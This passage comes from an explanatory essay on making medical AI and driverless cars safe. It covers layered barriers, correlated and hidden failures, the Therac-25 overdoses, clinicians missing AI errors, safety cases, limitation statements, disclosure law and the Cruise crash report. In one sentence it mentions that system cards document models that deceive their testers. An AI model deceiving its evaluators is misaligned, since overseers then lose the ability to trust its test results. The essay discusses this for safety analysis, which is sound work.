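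If that costs too much, the hospital can restrict the operating domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. It might use the program only for adults with healthy kidneys and for 40 common drugs. Suppose the patients this leaves out are 5% of the total but suffer half of the severe errors. Sending them to a careful pharmacist would prevent nearly half of all severe errors, and the program would still handle 95% of patients. The hospital also needs a way to enforce the domain, because a system can leave it by mistake, as the Waymo that stopped on US 101 did because of a routing error.

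Within the domain, engineers can add simple limits that work independently of the AI. For the dosing assistant, this could be a table of the maximum permitted dose for each drug and a few lines of code that block anything higher. An engineer can check every entry in the table, which nobody can do with the inside of a language model. But each limit has to suit almost every patient. If the table allows 100 mg and a patient with failing kidneys can tolerate only 20 mg, a proposed dose of 60 mg will pass.

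Another barrier is a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which switches to a safe fallback when a patient does not resemble those in the training data. If 100 of 10,000 patients are unusual, and the detector flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else, it will send 575 patients to the pharmacist, 495 of them unnecessarily. The other 20 unusual patients will still get a dose from the program. Setting the detector to catch more of them would mean more false alarms.

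The fallback must also be safe. Withholding a proposal is fine if a pharmacist is on duty and the patient can wait, but a patient in septic shock can't wait. For urgent drugs, the hospital would need something like a printed protocol with a standard starting dose. Driverless cars have a similar problem. Stopping is safe on most streets but dangerous on a freeway, where some of the Apollo Go taxis in Wuhan stopped.

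Warnings are the weakest barrier, because even a well-written one prevents nothing unless somebody reads it, believes it, has time to act and knows what to do. Designers often start with warnings because they cost little, but they should add them last, to cover any dangers that the other barriers don't remove.

### When barriers fail together

Suppose two barriers each fail to stop a dangerous dose once in 1,000 times. The chance that both fail is

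P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If the failures are independent, meaning that A's failure makes no difference to B, the probability that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Otherwise the probability can be far higher. The last column assumes that the program proposes 100,000 dangerous doses a year across all its hospitals.

| Share of A's failures in which B fails too | Chance that both fail | Dangerous doses that reach patients each year |
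|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |

Barriers often fail together because they use the same information. Suppose a child weighs 20 kg, but someone reads the scale in pounds and enters 44 kg. At 2 mg per kilogram, the right dose is 40 mg, but the program proposes 88 mg. A limit of 3 mg per kilogram should block anything above 60 mg for this child, but with the wrong weight it allows up to 132 mg. The doctor checks the proposal against the weight on the screen and finds it correct. Another limit based on the recorded weight would not help, but one based on the child's age probably would.

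### Hidden failures

Engineers call a failure evident if people notice it during normal work, and hidden if they notice it only when they need the part that failed. A crash in a dosing program is an evident failure. An update that deletes half of the program's maximum-dose table causes a hidden one, because the program goes on proposing mostly correct doses and nobody notices that a limit is missing until a patient gets an overdose.

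How well a barrier protects therefore depends on how often somebody tests it. Suppose the limit stops working once in 1,000 days on average. If the hospital tests it once a year, the limit will be out of action about 16% of the time. Testing monthly reduces this to 1.5%, and testing every two days reduces it to 0.1%. Frequent testing is easy enough with software, since a script can submit an absurd dose for an imaginary patient and check that the limit blocks it.

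A barrier that stops a system's errors can also hide them. If a dose limit blocks three overdoses a week that a program has recommended, but keeps no record of them, the hospital will see a program that has never harmed anyone and may conclude that the limit is no longer needed.

### The Therac-25

The makers of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made nearly the same mistake. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six people massive overdoses. Leveson gives a detailed account in *Medical Devices*.

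The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. X-rays needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a metal filter absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the filter into place. If the machine fired at the X-ray setting with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient got an enormous dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced many of them with software checks in the Therac-25.

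AECL's 1983 safety analysis was a fault tree that left out programming errors. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either figure. If the second figure is a probability per treatment, the computer would select the wrong mode once in 250 million treatments on average. Eleven machines each treating 30 patients a day would take more than 2,000 years to give that many treatments.

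*System Safety* explains that the analysts trusted the software because much of it had run on older machines for years without detectable errors. But those machines had hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 had one of the same faults, and nobody recognised it until after the accidents, because the interlocks had kept it from hurting anyone.

In March 1986 a man came to a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for his ninth treatment, which was supposed to deliver 180 rads to his back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the slip and changed it to "e" for electrons. The software could miss a change made within about eight seconds, while the magnets were still adjusting, and this operator was fast. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The machine classed the problem as minor and displayed a dose that was too low. The operator pressed the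 key to proceed, as she often did, and the machine fired again.

The man had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, around 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. He died five months later. The sensors had shown a low dose because the beam was too strong for them to measure. The operator couldn't see or hear her patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The machine's frequent malfunctions had also made her less attentive. A therapist at another clinic reported 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator's instructors had told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

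An AECL engineer told the hospital the same thing after the accident. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later it fatally overdosed a second patient there. AECL had blamed an earlier accident on a faulty switch, changed the switch and calculated that this made the machine 100,000 times safer. It cited the calculation when another hospital reported a burn. Leveson suspects that someone had multiplied the switch's failure rate by those of the other interlocks as if the failures were independent. After the last accidents, AECL added hardware safeguards.

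Thirty years later, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, drew the more radical conclusion that engineers should not base safety decisions on predicted probabilities at all. In every software accident she had investigated or read about, managers had relied on a calculation that the accident could not happen. She points to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as a model to follow, because it accepts only evidence that somebody can verify. Before the programme began, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the 54 years afterwards, it lost none that SUBSAFE covered.

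At the old rate it would have lost about 18, so luck cannot explain the record. But SUBSAFE changed many things, and no one can tell from the record how much the ban on probabilities contributed. Ashmore's case for rough estimates still stands, because a hospital needs some way to decide which barrier to improve first. A reasonable compromise is to use such estimates to find weak points, but never to justify leaving out a barrier.

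### Human review as a barrier

In many medical uses of AI, the last barrier is a clinician who checks the output, and in some uses the clinician is the only barrier. The calculation above assumed that each barrier fails once in 1,000 times, but experiments suggest that clinicians miss errors far more often.

In 2025 Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to respond to 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the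 doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. If reviewers miss 70% of errors, review reduces the danger by less than a third.

Training in AI does not solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT while working on six invented cases, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions that some of the doctors received. Those doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the comparison group, which received correct suggestions. Part of the gap may therefore come from missing help rather than misleading advice.

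Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images, far more often than any hospital would accept. Errors in real use would be rarer, which might make readers even less watchful.

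The results from working clinics are mixed. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which staff at 16 Kenyan clinics had asked a GPT-4o-based assistant for advice. The assistant made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of them, with major safety concerns in 37. The clinicians appear to have followed 25 of these recommendations fully and 42 partly, so their own review completely stopped only 42% of them. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

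The assistant also reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 consultations, while its harmful advice entered the final record in 67. It may well have done more good than harm. But clinicians took up more than half of the harmful advice, and the assistant dealt with only about a fifth of the risks already in their notes. Its harmful recommendations were broadly the same kinds of mistakes that clinicians made themselves, mostly the wrong medication or a missed diagnosis. If people and software tend to make the same kinds of mistakes, human review is not an independent safeguard.

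Some errors are much easier to catch than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in a children's emergency department, released in October as a preprint on medRxiv. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from the usual templates or drafted by a language model, and analyzed 117 cases. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements unsupported by the record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had spelled out wrongly.

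The difference makes sense because a doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice an invented finding, but a plausible wrong expansion of an abbreviation reads like any other medical text. Bizarre expansions are easier to spot, such as when the assistant in Kenya expanded "FGC", short for fair general condition, as "female genital circumcision". None of the 117 final records in the emergency trial contained a seriously consequential discrepancy, but with 58 AI drafts the rule of three excludes only rates above about 5%. A hospital also can't judge its reviewers by how much they edit, since the doctors in this trial changed most of the drafts and still missed 16 wrong expansions.

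According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. A hospital could therefore strengthen review by having doctors enter a dose before the program displays one, though this would lose much of the time the program saves.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports another trial, in which 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the researchers had planted the errors, and other models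 may recognise a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves.

Clinicians can also write a document together with the AI instead of checking a finished draft. *For the record*, a review of voice software for clinical notes, reports that notes drafted this way had the highest approval rates. A high approval rate does not prove that a note is accurate, and the review also warns that AI-drafted notes read fluently but can contain inventions or omissions serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

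Hospitals can also use AI to check prescriptions instead of proposing doses. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), pharmacists at a Chinese teaching hospital looked for mistakes in 213 prescriptions. Working alone, they found 5 of the 11 inappropriate doses, and with an AI's help they found all 11. The sample is tiny, but an AI that checks prescriptions adds a barrier to the existing ones, as long as the pharmacists don't check less carefully because of it, whereas an AI that proposes doses adds a new source of error that the existing barriers have to catch.

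Leveson's judgement on the Therac-25 also applies to high-stakes AI systems. Designers should not rely on operators to check a system without giving them some means of detecting its errors, and it is unfair to blame operators for missing errors the system did not show them.

### Safety cases and guards around the AI

Somebody has to judge whether all these barriers together are enough. In many dangerous industries, the operator has to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. For the dosing assistant, the main claim might be that it causes at most one fatal overdose in 100 million prescriptions. Under it would come narrower claims, each with its own evidence:

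1. The program proposes a dose above the permitted maximum at most once in 1,000 prescriptions. *Evidence: 3,000 realistic test cases without such a dose.*
2. The limit lets through at most one in 100,000 of those doses. *Evidence: a pharmacist's check of every entry in the table, an engineer's proof of the code, and a test every day.*
3. Doses below the maximum almost never kill a patient within the operating domain. *Evidence: studies of the drugs concerned.*
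4. Patients outside the domain always go to a pharmacist. *Evidence: records of where the hospital sent them.*

Writing this down lets a critic attack it. She might ask where the patient's weight used in the limit comes from, and find that the second claim fails for children. But authors who already believe in a system may collect only the evidence that supports it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

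The first two claims illustrate why Bloomfield and Rushby want to rely on conventional components around an AI rather than on the AI itself. Together they imply that a dose above the maximum reaches a patient at most once in 100 million prescriptions. Showing this by testing the whole program would take 300 million prescriptions without an overdose. With the limit in place, 3,000 tests of the AI are enough, because the AI doesn't have to be nearly as reliable as the whole program. Almost all the confidence comes from a small component that people can fully understand. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to the way engineers have long used bought-in software of unknown quality inside critical equipment.

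This approach works only where a simple component can recognise a dangerous output. The third claim is weaker than the first two because no table can list every patient for whom a normal dose is fatal. Omissions are even harder to guard against, because a limit can block a drug but cannot supply one that the program failed to propose. A general chatbot can give dangerous advice in too many forms for a short list of forbidden outputs to cover.

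In a driverless car, a simple program can calculate whether there is room to brake once it knows there is a pedestrian ahead, but only another trained model can detect the pedestrian from camera images. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for such a car has to contain some AI. They suggest reducing the trust placed in it by using several different systems to perceive the scene, dividing the operating domain into very narrow parts and surrounding the guard with simpler guards. They therefore present the choice between guarding an AI and improving it as a matter of degree. Their case for guards is strong for medicines, where most of the relevant facts are already numbers in a record, and weaker for open conversation, where developers have little choice but to improve the model too.

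### Whether accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems no set of barriers will prevent accidents forever. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its operators do not expect, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In a system that is both, small failures that would be harmless separately will eventually combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents normal, even when they are rare, because they follow from the system's structure. He also thought that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding parts and interactions. Bloomfield and Rushby count Chernobyl, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the CrowdStrike software outage among accidents of this type.

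Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In these high-reliability organisations, people report their own mistakes without fear of punishment and rehearse emergencies constantly. In a crisis, whoever knows most about the problem takes charge, whatever their rank.

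Neither side has decisive evidence, because a believer in normal accidents can attribute any good record to luck, and the Berkeley group chose its organisations because they had good records. Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the optimists' theory to fit better, but he found a long series of near misses, some caused by safety devices, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

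An AI developer can make use of the dispute without settling it, because developers partly choose how tightly a system's steps are coupled. If a program controls an infusion pump directly, nobody has time to notice a mistake, but several people do if a nurse gives the dose half an hour after the program proposes it.

The copies of a program are also tightly coupled if they all receive an update on the same day. Suppose the assistant proposes 100,000 doses a day, and an update introduces an error that kills one patient per 10,000 doses. If every hospital installs it at once and the developer needs 20 days to find the cause, about 200 people die. If 1% of the hospitals install it first, about two people die in the same time. But two deaths are much harder to notice than 200, so the developer has to investigate every unexpected death in those first hospitals before sending the update to the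 rest.

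## Documenting and communicating what a system cannot do reliably

A developer that traces two deaths to its latest update knows something that doctors and patients at the other hospitals do not. So does a company whose tests find a group of patients or a kind of question that its system handles badly. Either one should publish a limitation statement, which describes where and how the system fails, how often, and with what consequences.

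Developers should disclose what a system cannot do reliably because people cannot consent to a danger, refuse it or guard against it unless they know about it. Users have almost no chance of discovering a rare failure for themselves, but the developer has the test results. In the version of the screening example where all eight new victims have unusual scans, they die if the developer says nothing, even though nobody has lied, and survive if it tells the health service which scans to give to doctors.

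A pedestrian can do nothing with a driverless car's test results, because she cannot choose which cars drive past her. Someone has to use the results on her behalf, so developers owe candour to regulators as well as to customers. Developers may withhold details that would help attackers, such as the exact wording that makes a chatbot explain how to prepare a poison, as long as they disclose that the failure exists and how often it occurs. They must also have a duty to test for failures that could kill someone, because a duty to disclose alone would reward companies for not looking for them.

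### Whether doctors must tell patients that they use AI

Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that doctors do nothing wrong if they don't tell patients they consulted an AI system. His argument covers systems that advise doctors and do not change after release.

Hatherley rejects the argument that patients should be told about the software because it may be biased or may perform worse in a new hospital. He argues that a system with such faults should play a very small part in decisions, or none, until hospitals, regulators and developers have dealt with them. In his view, asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the people who could reduce it. He also sees a double standard, since nobody makes doctors disclose their own unconscious biases.

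Patients might also decide differently if they knew that their doctor had used an AI system. According to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, some US jurisdictions require doctors to disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable physician would. Hatherley, following the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, compares an AI recommendation with other influences on a doctor's judgement, such as "vague memories from a medical school lecture", which no doctor has to list. He adds that patients' reactions cannot settle whether doctors must disclose their use of AI. In a homophobic society, many patients would decide differently if they knew that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would not owe them that information.

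The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm hold that patients may refuse AI because of rational concerns about its effects on society. Hatherley answers that the same reasoning would let them refuse any medical practice that raises such concerns, and that hospitals might have to keep a second set of scanners without AI. Others object that software can have built-in values. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, ranked treatments by how long patients were likely to live, not by their quality of life. Hatherley points out that textbooks contain such values too, and that the doctor can still discuss the options with the patient.

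He also worries that disclosure could protect hospitals instead of patients. A hospital that tells everyone about its AI may claim to have done its duty while it keeps using a bad system.

Three papers give good replies to parts of this. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues that patients who know AI contributed to a scan can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* appeals to honesty, and observes that a patient who dislikes AI may never think to ask about it. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* takes a middle position, arguing that patients have no unrestricted right to choose which tools their doctor thinks with, but that a patient who objects because the model may not have been validated on people like her has a better case than one who simply wants to ban the technology.

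Some fertility clinics use software to help select embryos and already have to decide what to tell patients about it. Some of the patients interviewed for *Two sides of the same algorithm* wanted to hear about the software's limits and known biases. One professional favoured giving patients as much information as possible "without freaking them out". *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* acknowledges that separate disclosure might seem unnecessary, because patients have already agreed to have somebody select an embryo.

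Hatherley is right about the bare announcement that a clinic uses AI, because it gives a patient almost nothing to act on. His answer to the argument from risk is less convincing, because it assumes that hospitals can make the remaining risk too small to mention before they start using a system. Severe errors may persist in some groups of patients even when the average error rate is low. If a developer has tried its tool on only twelve pregnant women, a pregnant patient has a reason to want to know that, whatever she thinks of AI in general. The comparison with textbooks also fails, because a good doctor can see which patients a textbook does not fit, but she learns about a program's weak spots only if someone tells her. Hatherley himself lists telling clinicians about a system's limitations in writing as a way to reduce risk, so his argument does not count against the developer's duty to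 inform doctors.

### From datasheets to system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those supplied with electronic components. It would record where the data came from, whom they describe and which uses to avoid. A year later Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed the model card, a short document that gives a model's intended uses and its error rates for different groups of people. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its results by age and sex showed that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than other people.

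Model cards spread quickly, but developers often left the most useful sections empty. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently, while the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those they most often left out.

Companies that develop large language models now publish system cards, which cover both the model and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is about 120 pages long. System cards tend to be detailed about biological weapons, hacking and models that deceive their testers, but they usually omit figures a doctor might want, such as how often a model recommends ten times the right dose.

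The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall probably comes from new questions and newly included companies. But developers were especially secretive about how people use their models and what effects the models have, which is the information a limitation statement needs.

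Documents for medical software have similar gaps, even though a regulator reviews the software. In 2025 John Lin and colleagues examined the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023. About 95% contained no demographic information about the patients tested, and only 24% gave the device's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it correctly identifies. A hospital that buys a device may get more information than the summary contains, but patients and outside researchers generally can't.

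### What European and American rules require

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires every high-risk system to come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the purpose is to let deployers (the organisations that use a system) understand its outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions must include the system's expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, including foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, they must also include its performance for particular groups of people.

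These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. If a company lawfully puts a type of system on the market before its date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A dosing program released in July 2028 could therefore be exempt from Article 13 for years.

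The instructions also go to the hospital, not to its patients. The Act's current duties for general-purpose chatbots are lighter. Since August 2025, companies that make the underlying models have had to give businesses that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Since August 2026, new chatbots have had to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI. Neither duty requires companies to tell users how often the system fails.

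American guidance is more specific but is not binding. In a draft from January 2025, the FDA recommends that the labelling of AI-enabled devices describe "all known limitations", performance across important subgroups of patients, and confidence intervals for every performance estimate. For example, if a model's training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, doctors may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that diagnosis. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the draft and drafting advice on generative AI are among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

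The larger gap in the FDA's labelling advice concerns generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. According to MedTech Dive, no device now on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way, while consumer tools are multiplying. The labelling advice therefore does not yet help with the chatbots that patients consult.

The FDA's draft illustrates good documentation with a made-up program that screens for "Disease X" using a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In a study of 25,000 patients, 5,000 had the disease and the program found 4,200 of them. For ordinary readers, the example scales these results down to 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. The program identifies 168 of them and wrongly flags 136 healthy people.

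Reporting that a system detects 168 of the 200 sick people among 1,000 patients is far better than reporting "sensitivity 84%", but readers still have to subtract to learn that 32 sick people get a reassuring result. Those 32 are in the most danger, and a good limitation statement would begin with them. Of the 1,000 patients, 696 get a negative result, and about one in 22 of them has the disease.

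The figures also depend on who takes the test. In a population where only 1% had Disease X, the program would raise about twenty false alarms for each case it found. The study excluded patients with pacemakers, but the example's description of the program's intended patients does not mention them. A doctor who read only that description would not know that the results may not hold for a patient with a pacemaker.

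### Turning a disclaimer into a limitation statement

Many chatbots carry a notice such as "may make mistakes, verify important information". The notice applies equally to every answer, so it does not help users decide which answers to check. A nurse cannot check every dose from first principles, and would have little need for the chatbot if she could.

Suppose instead that the developer of the hospital dosing assistant has had pharmacists judge its answers to 31,800 realistic questions:

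| Patient in the question | Questions | Severe errors | Measured rate | 95% upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with poor kidney function | 1,500 | 3 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 190 |
| Pregnant woman | 300 | 0 | None observed | 1 in 100 |
| Any other adult | 30,000 | 0 | None observed | 1 in 10,000 |
| Child | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | No bound |

The developer could truthfully report three severe errors in 31,800 questions, or about one in 10,600. That figure would mislead staff on a kidney ward, where the measured rate is 21 times as high.

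The row for pregnant women is the easiest to misread. The true error rate for pregnant women could be as high as 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 190 for kidney patients, even though "zero errors" looks safer than "1 in 500". When testers have seen no failures, the developer should report the number of trials and the upper bound, not just 0%. For example, it could write, "We saw no severe errors in 300 questions about pregnant women. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100." The developer should also say who judged the answers and whether the questions were really different from one another, because both affect the bound. "We have received no reports of harm" is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how many people used the program or whether anyone checked what happened to them.

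From these results and a look at the three errors, the developer could write the following statement:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Failure | The program may propose a normal dose of a drug that the patient's kidneys cannot clear. |
| Conditions | The patient has poor kidney function and the record contains no recent kidney test. |
| Rate | Pharmacists found 3 severe errors in 1,500 questions about adults with poor kidney function (1 in 500). The true rate could be as high as 1 in 190. |
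| Severity | The drug can build up in the body and kill the patient. |
| Groups affected | All three errors concerned patients over 75. Three cases are too few to show that younger patients are safe. |
| Gaps in testing | We have not tested the program for children, or in any language except English. We asked only 300 questions about pregnant women and saw no severe errors, so the true rate for them could be as high as 1 in 100. |
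| How to notice it | The proposal shows no kidney test result from the past week. |
| What to do | Do not give the drug until a pharmacist has worked out the dose from a new test. |

A hospital can use this information to plan. If its staff ask 2,000 questions a year about patients with poor kidney function, it should expect about four severe errors and prepare for ten. It may decide to have a pharmacist handle all such patients, or not to use the program.

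The statement also exposes a design fault. If the errors happen when a kidney test is missing, the developer could make the program withhold a dose until someone enters the test result. A warning is no substitute for a feasible safer design, so the developer should make that change and keep the statement for whatever danger remains. A disclaimer, by contrast, mainly protects the company, which can answer any complaint by saying it told people to check. Whatever its legal effect, a disclaimer achieves little morally if the user had no practical way to check.

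Disclaimers have become rare in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Sonali Sharma and colleagues at Stanford asked successive generations of language models 500 such questions and checked whether the answers included a reminder that they were not professional advice. The share that did fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to about 1% for models from 2025. Losing these reminders may matter for users who take a chatbot for a doctor, but they never included a failure rate or a way to recognise an error.

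### Whether anyone reads the warnings

A complete list of limitations can lead readers to overlook the serious ones. Hospital software that interrupts doctors with drug warnings has a similar problem. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Ignoring them was often reasonable, because many concerned trivial risks or did not apply to the patient. But doctors who get used to dismissing warnings may also dismiss a serious one.

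People may also take a warning too seriously, especially if it uses words instead of numbers. In a 2004 study by Peter Knapp and colleagues, patients on statins who read that inflammation of the pancreas was a "rare" side effect put their chance of getting it at 18% on average. Those who read the actual figure, 0.04%, put it at 2.1%, still about fifty times too high. A developer that writes "in rare cases, the program may propose a dangerous dose" could frighten people away from a program that would have made them safer.

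Both problems are smaller when a warning appears only where it applies. Suppose a hospital's staff ask the dosing assistant 40,000 questions a year, and a pharmacist needs five minutes to check a dose. Checking every answer would take more than 3,300 hours, about two full-time jobs, so nobody will do it. Checking only the 2,000 answers about patients with poor kidney function would take 167 hours. The full statement can stay in the manual for the hospital's safety committee. When a nurse opens such a patient's record, she sees two lines: "No recent kidney test. Ask a pharmacist before giving this drug."

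The FDA's draft similarly treats missing or unclear information as a risk in its own right. It recommends that developers put information where users need it and test whether users can understand and apply it in real clinical decisions. There is some evidence that doctors respond to such information. In the 2026 trial with 72 doctors, those who saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case did better than the rest. The trial does not separate their effects, but the signal seems more likely to have helped, because only the signal differed between good and bad advice.

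Developers could measure this before release by giving 200 nurses a set of cases in which the program makes the kidney error, showing half the nurses the statement, and counting how many in each group stop the dose. If the numbers are about the same, they have to rewrite the statement or change the program.

### Reporting failures after release

The reliability of a limitation statement depends on the tests behind it, and real use will reveal failures that nobody tested for. In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices to the FDA, normally within 30 days. Much of the AI in hospitals is not legally a medical device, so the agency may never hear about an error made by, for example, a program that writes up consultations.

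In August 2026 ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, extended its confidential Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses of AI tools. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes ECRI's survey of 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety and risk. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9%, or about eleven people, confirmed that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure, but the article is inconsistent about whether they were unsure that errors had occurred or that errors had reached patients. Either is worrying, because it is these leaders' job to know.

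Near misses are valuable because they far outnumber deaths. If a pharmacist stops a tenfold overdose, no patient comes to harm, but the report describes a flaw that could kill someone at a hospital without a pharmacist on duty. Other hospitals learn more from a report of a software flaw than from a report that a tired doctor miscalculated a dose, because every hospital running the same version of the software probably has the same flaw.

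Reports cannot provide a failure rate, though. Suppose ECRI receives twelve reports of severe errors by a program that doctors have used a million times. If staff report every severe error, the rate is 12 in a million, but if they notice and report only one in twenty, it is 240 in a million. The number of reports may also rise because hospitals have become more careful, even if the program has not become worse, and a hospital may report nothing because it isn't checking for errors.

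Whether people report an error depends on what happens to them afterwards. To encourage reporting in American aviation, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting their reports in confidence in the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. A similar system would suit hospital staff who accepted a bad AI recommendation and are reluctant to report it. Developers have a different incentive to stay silent, since a report may lose them customers, so the case for requiring them to report is stronger.

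### What Cruise left out

The collision that led to the end of Cruise's driverless taxis shows how disclosure can fail even where reporting is compulsory. On 2 October 2023, a human driver's car threw a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

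The human driver was mainly at fault for the first impact, but the dragging was Cruise's own problem, and any car in the fleet could have repeated it. The next day, Cruise's staff met officials from the city, the state and NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to a later investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise. The company's representatives did not mention it in these meetings. They intended to rely on the full video to show it, but a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the end. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it received the full footage only ten days later. Cruise denied holding anything back.

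Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. US companies have to report such crashes to NHTSA, and Cruise's first reports also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise's leaders or employees had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Managers were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first impact.

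California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November the company recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaves after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In December it laid off about a quarter of its staff. The California Public Utilities Commission later fined it $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

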